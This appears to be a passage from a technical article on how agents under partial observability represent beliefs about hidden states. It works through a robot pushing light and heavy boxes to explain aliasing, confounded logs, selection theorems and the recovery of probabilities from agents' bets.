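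Aliasing doesn't always lead to worse decisions. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, calculate the loss for an agent with two actions. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the costs of the two actions in a given hidden state, and let $\mathbb{E}$ be the average over the hidden states that fit the history. Compared with an agent that can see the hidden state, the unavoidable loss is

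$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathbb{E}|\delta| - |\mathbb{E}\,\delta|\right).$$

Suppose the robot wants to move the box and can either push it or use a winch that moves any box with probability 0.5. Compared with the winch, pushing raises the probability of success by 0.4 for a light box and lowers it by 0.3 for a heavy one. If light and heavy boxes are equally likely, $\mathbb{E}|\delta|$ is 0.35 and $|\mathbb{E}\,\delta|$ is 0.05, so the loss is 0.15. A robot that knows the weight succeeds with probability 0.7, and one that doesn't can do no better than 0.55. If the winch worked only one time in ten, pushing would be better for both weights and the loss would be zero. Better memory removes the loss if the robot has seen the box's label, but not if the boxes have no labels.

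### Classes that stand for beliefs

Without labels, the robot has to judge a box's weight from how it responds. If the history makes the box light with probability $b$, a push moves it with probability

$$0.9b + 0.2(1 - b) = 0.2 + 0.7b.$$

When the box is equally likely to be light or heavy, a push has a 0.55 chance of success. The internal states that represent these even odds form a separate class from the class for known light boxes and the class for known heavy ones. After a successful push, the chance that the next one succeeds rises to the earlier figure of 0.77. If the network tracks this change, its internal state moves to another class, even though the box is the same.

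The class therefore represents a belief about the box rather than a property of it. A single light box can pass through many classes as evidence accumulates, and a light box and a heavy one can share a class. Two kinds of box can produce any number of classes, so the number of classes no longer shows how many kinds of thing the network distinguishes. This belief is the belief state that Shai and colleagues found in trained transformers. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* describes a network's memory in general as an approximation of the belief state.

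Different beliefs can have the same effects. Suppose every red box is light and every blue box is heavy in one warehouse, and the reverse is true in another. The robot remembers which warehouse it is in but hasn't yet seen the box in front of it, and it has time for only one action.

| Belief | Red, light | Red, heavy | Blue, light | Blue, heavy | Look: sees red | Push: moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
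| First warehouse | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Second warehouse | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

The two beliefs have no kind of box in common, but the robot cannot tell them apart by only looking or only pushing. It could if it had time to look and then push, because a box that turned out to be red would move with probability 0.9 in the first warehouse and 0.2 in the second.

Looking and pushing do put the four kinds of box in four different classes once the robot has identified them. A set of tests can therefore separate all the states of the world without separating all the beliefs about them. Two beliefs $b$ and $b'$ are in the same class exactly when

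$$\sum_s \left[b(s) - b'(s)\right] P(y \mid do(i), s) = 0 \quad \text{for every intervention } i \text{ and outcome } y,$$

where $s$ runs over the hidden states. A belief about four kinds of box has three free numbers, and the two actions measure only two of them, the chance of red and the chance of light.

An agent may also need less than the full belief state. Meng and colleagues consider an agent that chooses between two actions to bring something as close as possible to a target $g$ on a flat surface, where the cost is the squared distance. The difference between the two expected costs is

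$$\kappa - 2\,g \cdot d,$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two average landing points and $\kappa$ is the difference between the average squared distances from the origin. These three numbers ($d$ has two components) determine the better action for every target. For example, if one push always moves a box 10 centimetres and another moves it 0 or 20 with equal probability, $d$ is zero and $\kappa$ is $100 - 200 = -100$, so the first push is better wherever the target is. A network trained on this task could choose perfectly without representing any probability for a hidden state, and classes based on its choices wouldn't reveal one.

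### When hidden knowledge guides the actions

Memory can't supply information that was never in the history. *DSSP* (2026), which trains robots to imitate an expert, notes that even a full history may not help if the expert relied on something the recordings leave out. In data about the effects of actions, such an unrecorded influence can cause confounding.

Suppose that in the mornings, a human operator who can feel each box's weight has the robot push only light ones. In the afternoons, a coin toss decides which boxes it pushes. The robot's network doesn't register weight, but it does register that the room is brighter in the morning. The box moves in 90 per cent of pushes in the morning log and 55 per cent in the afternoon log.

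Brightness has no effect on the boxes. If boxes were chosen at random and pushed, they would move with probability 0.55 from either internal state, so the two states belong to one class. A researcher who reads the log as a record of effects will split them. The researcher may also wrongly merge the morning state with a state in which the network has read a "light" label, because the figure for both is 0.9. Collecting more of the same data makes both wrong conclusions look more certain.

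The simplest repair is to toss the coin in the mornings too. Of 200 boxes, half of them light, the robot will then push about 50 light ones and 50 heavy ones. About 45 of the light ones and 10 of the heavy ones will move, or 55 per cent of those pushed. The operator can still control most of the boxes if a random tenth are decided by coin toss and marked in the log. The researcher can then use only the marked boxes, though collecting the same number of trials will take ten times as long.

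Random pushes may be too dangerous or expensive. In that case, the operator can record the weight of every box, whether or not the robot pushes it. The researcher then calculates

$$P(\text{moves} \mid do(\text{push}), h) = \sum_w P(w \mid h)\, P(\text{moves} \mid \text{push}, w, h),$$

where $w$ is the weight. If the operator approves every light box and one heavy box in ten, about 84 per cent of the pushed boxes move. Averaging over the weights of all the boxes, instead of only the pushed ones, gives 0.55 again.

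This fails if the operator never approves a heavy box, because the log then contains no pushes of heavy boxes to average. The researcher knows only that the robot pushed half of the boxes and that 90 per cent of those moved. If it had pushed the other half, all or none of them might have moved, so the true probability that pushing a box moves it is between 0.45 and 0.95. That range is too wide to place the morning state in a class, so the researcher should leave it undecided.

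### What capable agents have to remember

An agent that confuses light boxes with heavy ones makes mistakes, so an agent that makes few mistakes must somehow distinguish them. A selection theorem is a proof that uses this kind of reasoning to derive something about an agent's internal structure from its success. The term comes from John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems*.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved such a theorem in *General agents contain world models* for agents that can see the whole state of the world. They use either-or goals, in which the agent's first action commits it to making a certain transition happen either at most $k$ times in $n$ attempts or more than $k$ times. The agent then makes the attempts. If a push succeeds with probability 0.9 and the agent gets ten attempts, it should choose "more than $k$" for $k$ up to 8 and "at most $k$" from 9 onwards. The value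 of $k$ at which it switches gives an estimate of the probability.

An agent that succeeds at such goals for every transition therefore contains an approximate model of how the world responds to actions, even if nobody designed it to have one. The approximation improves as the agent handles longer goals. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no such model. Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn about hidden variables.

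When an agent can't see the whole state, its success depends on a mixture of hidden states, so its choices no longer isolate the probability of one transition. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) therefore defines goals by observations. Each test consists of a sequence of actions and a set of possible results. Before the sequence begins, the agent bets on whether the result will fall in the set, and the bet doesn't affect the world.

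Let $p$ be the probability that it will, given the history, and let $m = |p - \tfrac{1}{2}|$. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability $w$, its regret, the fraction by which it falls short of the best possible success rate, is

$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1 + 2m}.$$

For a light box and a single push, $m$ is 0.4, so an agent that bets wrongly a tenth of the time has a regret of 0.089. For the box of unknown weight, $m$ is only 0.05, and even an agent that always makes the worse bet has a regret of 0.18. Low regret is therefore strong evidence that an agent picks the better bet when there is a clear favourite, but weak evidence when the bets are close to even.

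#### The bound against aliasing

The agent's memory here means everything about the history that can affect its bets. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, as with the light and heavy boxes whose labels have turned out of view. If the agent's memory is the same after both, it must bet the same way after both. If an event is likely after one history and unlikely after the other, that bet will be wrong for at least one of them.

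Suppose the event has probability at least $\tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma$ after one history and at most $\tfrac{1}{2} - \gamma$ after the other. The probabilities of betting wrongly in the two cases add up to 1, and each wrong bet costs at least $c = 4\gamma/(1 + 2\gamma)$. If a fraction $q$ of the evaluation consists of such pairs that the memory merges, the average regret is at least

$$\frac{q\,c}{2}.$$

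For light and heavy boxes, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, so $\gamma$ can be 0.3 and $c$ is 0.75. An agent that has forgotten the labels and is tested only on such pairs has an average regret of at least 0.375, which it achieves by always betting that the box will move. If these pairs make up a tenth of the evaluation, the minimum falls to 0.0375. An agent with lower regret must remember at least some of the labels.

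The theorem covers agents that choose partly at random, and it uses average regret, so it still applies to an agent that fails completely on some tests. It doesn't require the agent to remember differences that never reverse a confident bet. For example, an agent can bet that the box will move both when the box is known to be light and when its weight is unknown. At a margin of 0.3, no sequence of pushes can require the agent to separate these cases, because any event with probability 0.8 or more for a light box has probability at least 0.4 for a box with an even chance of being light. At a margin of 0.1, a test of ten pushes is enough, because the probability that at least nine succeed is 0.74 for a light box and 0.37 for one of unknown weight.

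#### From bets to probabilities

Even perfect bets don't always reveal the probabilities behind them. In Nayebi's example, a screen will show either 0 forever or 1 forever, whatever the agent does, and the probability that it shows 0 is $r$. Every test has probability 0, $1 - r$, $r$ or 1. As long as $r$ is more than a half, the best bet depends only on whether the chosen set of results includes a run of 0s. Worlds with $r = 0.6$ and $r = 0.9$ therefore lead to the same bets on every test, but their response signatures differ.

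Nayebi recovers the probabilities by offering the agent a choice between the test and a lottery with a known chance of winning, $\lambda$. With ten lotteries at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, a perfect agent prefers the test to six of them if $r = 0.6$ and to nine if $r = 0.9$. With $K$ lotteries, the fraction of choices in favour of the test estimates its probability with an average squared error of at most

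$$2\bar{\delta} + \frac{1}{4K^2},$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average regret. For ten lotteries and a perfect agent, the typical error is at most 0.05. If the average regret is 0.01, the guarantee weakens to 0.15, so very good performance still leaves a fairly wide margin.

The lotteries can also reveal that an agent has learned the wrong probability from the operator's morning log. Such an agent expects a push to succeed with probability 0.9, when the true probability is 0.55. It still wins the simple bet as often as possible, because betting on movement is the right choice at either probability. But it wrongly prefers the push to the lotteries at 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85, for an average regret of about 0.08.

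### Facts about interventions and facts about single cases

In these tests, the agent carries out a prescribed action instead of waiting for someone else to choose one. The recovered probabilities therefore concern interventions, provided that the agent choosing an action is equivalent to setting it. Nayebi proves this for fully observed worlds and adds any mismatch between choosing and setting to the error.

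Counterfactual facts describe what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi uses two devices to show why the theorems don't recover these facts. Each device has two buttons, tosses a hidden coin, and displays 0 or 1. The first always displays the coin's result. The second displays the result if the agent presses button 0 and the opposite if it presses button 1. On both devices, each button gives a 1 half the time.

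Suppose the agent presses button 0 and sees a 1. If it had pressed button 1 instead, the first device would have displayed 1 and the second 0. But bets on what a press will display can't distinguish the devices, because the probabilities are the same for both. A perfect agent doesn't need to distinguish them, and interventional classes group them together.

Someone who controls the randomness can also see what a different action would have done under the same random noise. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) used simulations to pair each outcome with this alternative. Training on the pairs helped only a model with a built-in causal structure, and only in the larger simulated systems. A researcher studying a language model could likewise save the random seed along with the internal state, rerun the model under another intervention, and record both results as a pair. These pairs would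 be a new kind of outcome and might split classes that ordinary response signatures don't.

### Finding classes inside capable agents

Before examining a network, researchers can use Nayebi's bound to predict distinctions in its memory. If an agent does well on a family of tests, they can list pairs of histories that call for opposite, confident bets, and the agent's memory must differ between the two histories in most of those pairs. If the estimated classes put both histories together in many of the pairs, the estimates may be wrong, or the researchers may have examined only part of the memory. The final layer of a transformer, for example, can lack distinctions that other layers keep.

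The bound doesn't determine which layer holds a distinction or in what form. An agent may also keep distinctions that no test rewards, such as the brightness of the room. Nayebi proves that if two agents' regrets approach zero and neither keeps unnecessary distinctions, their memories divide the histories in the same way, apart from the names of the classes. The proof assumes that for every pair of histories the tests treat differently, some bet has a clear favourite after each history, and the two favourites are opposite. At a margin of 0.3, pushes alone can't meet this condition for a light box and a box of unknown weight. Trained networks probably also keep many unnecessary distinctions, so the result is better evidence that capable agents share certain distinctions than that they share a whole partition.

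It also matters whether the agent's goals refer to hidden states or only to observations. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that a capable agent's choices reveal the true transition probabilities even when the agent can't observe the state at all. The goals in this theorem refer to the hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without any sign that it has done so. After its first choice, it can succeed by acting at random. Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive and notes that an agent whose goals refer only to observations may not need to know the underlying world. Nayebi's goals refer only to observations, and they recover predictions about observations, not the hidden states behind them.

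These results are limited because no agent is good at everything. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that any imperfect agent of a certain simple type will fall short by any chosen margin on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore give guarantees for one transition at a time. If an agent comes within 5 per cent of the best possible success rate on ten-step goals about a push that works with probability 0.9, researchers can infer that probability from its choices to within about 0.06. A model built from the agent's behaviour can be badly wrong about transitions that don't pass this kind of test. The procedure also needs the true probability as an input, so researchers can use it to check an agent against a world they already understand, but not to learn about an unfamiliar one.

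Measuring Nayebi's regret raises a similar difficulty, because it requires knowing or estimating the best possible success rate. Nayebi's paper is purely theoretical, and nobody has yet used its bound to predict the classes in a particular network. The closest experiment, by Richens and colleagues, used a fully observed world with 20 states and five actions. They recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

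Richens and colleagues also note that their theorem shows only that an agent's behaviour encodes a model of the world, not that the agent uses the model to plan. Researchers usually test whether an agent uses such a model by editing an internal representation, but Richens and colleagues warn that this test can be circular, because only an agent that already has a causal model of the world would respond to the edits in a consistently sensible way.
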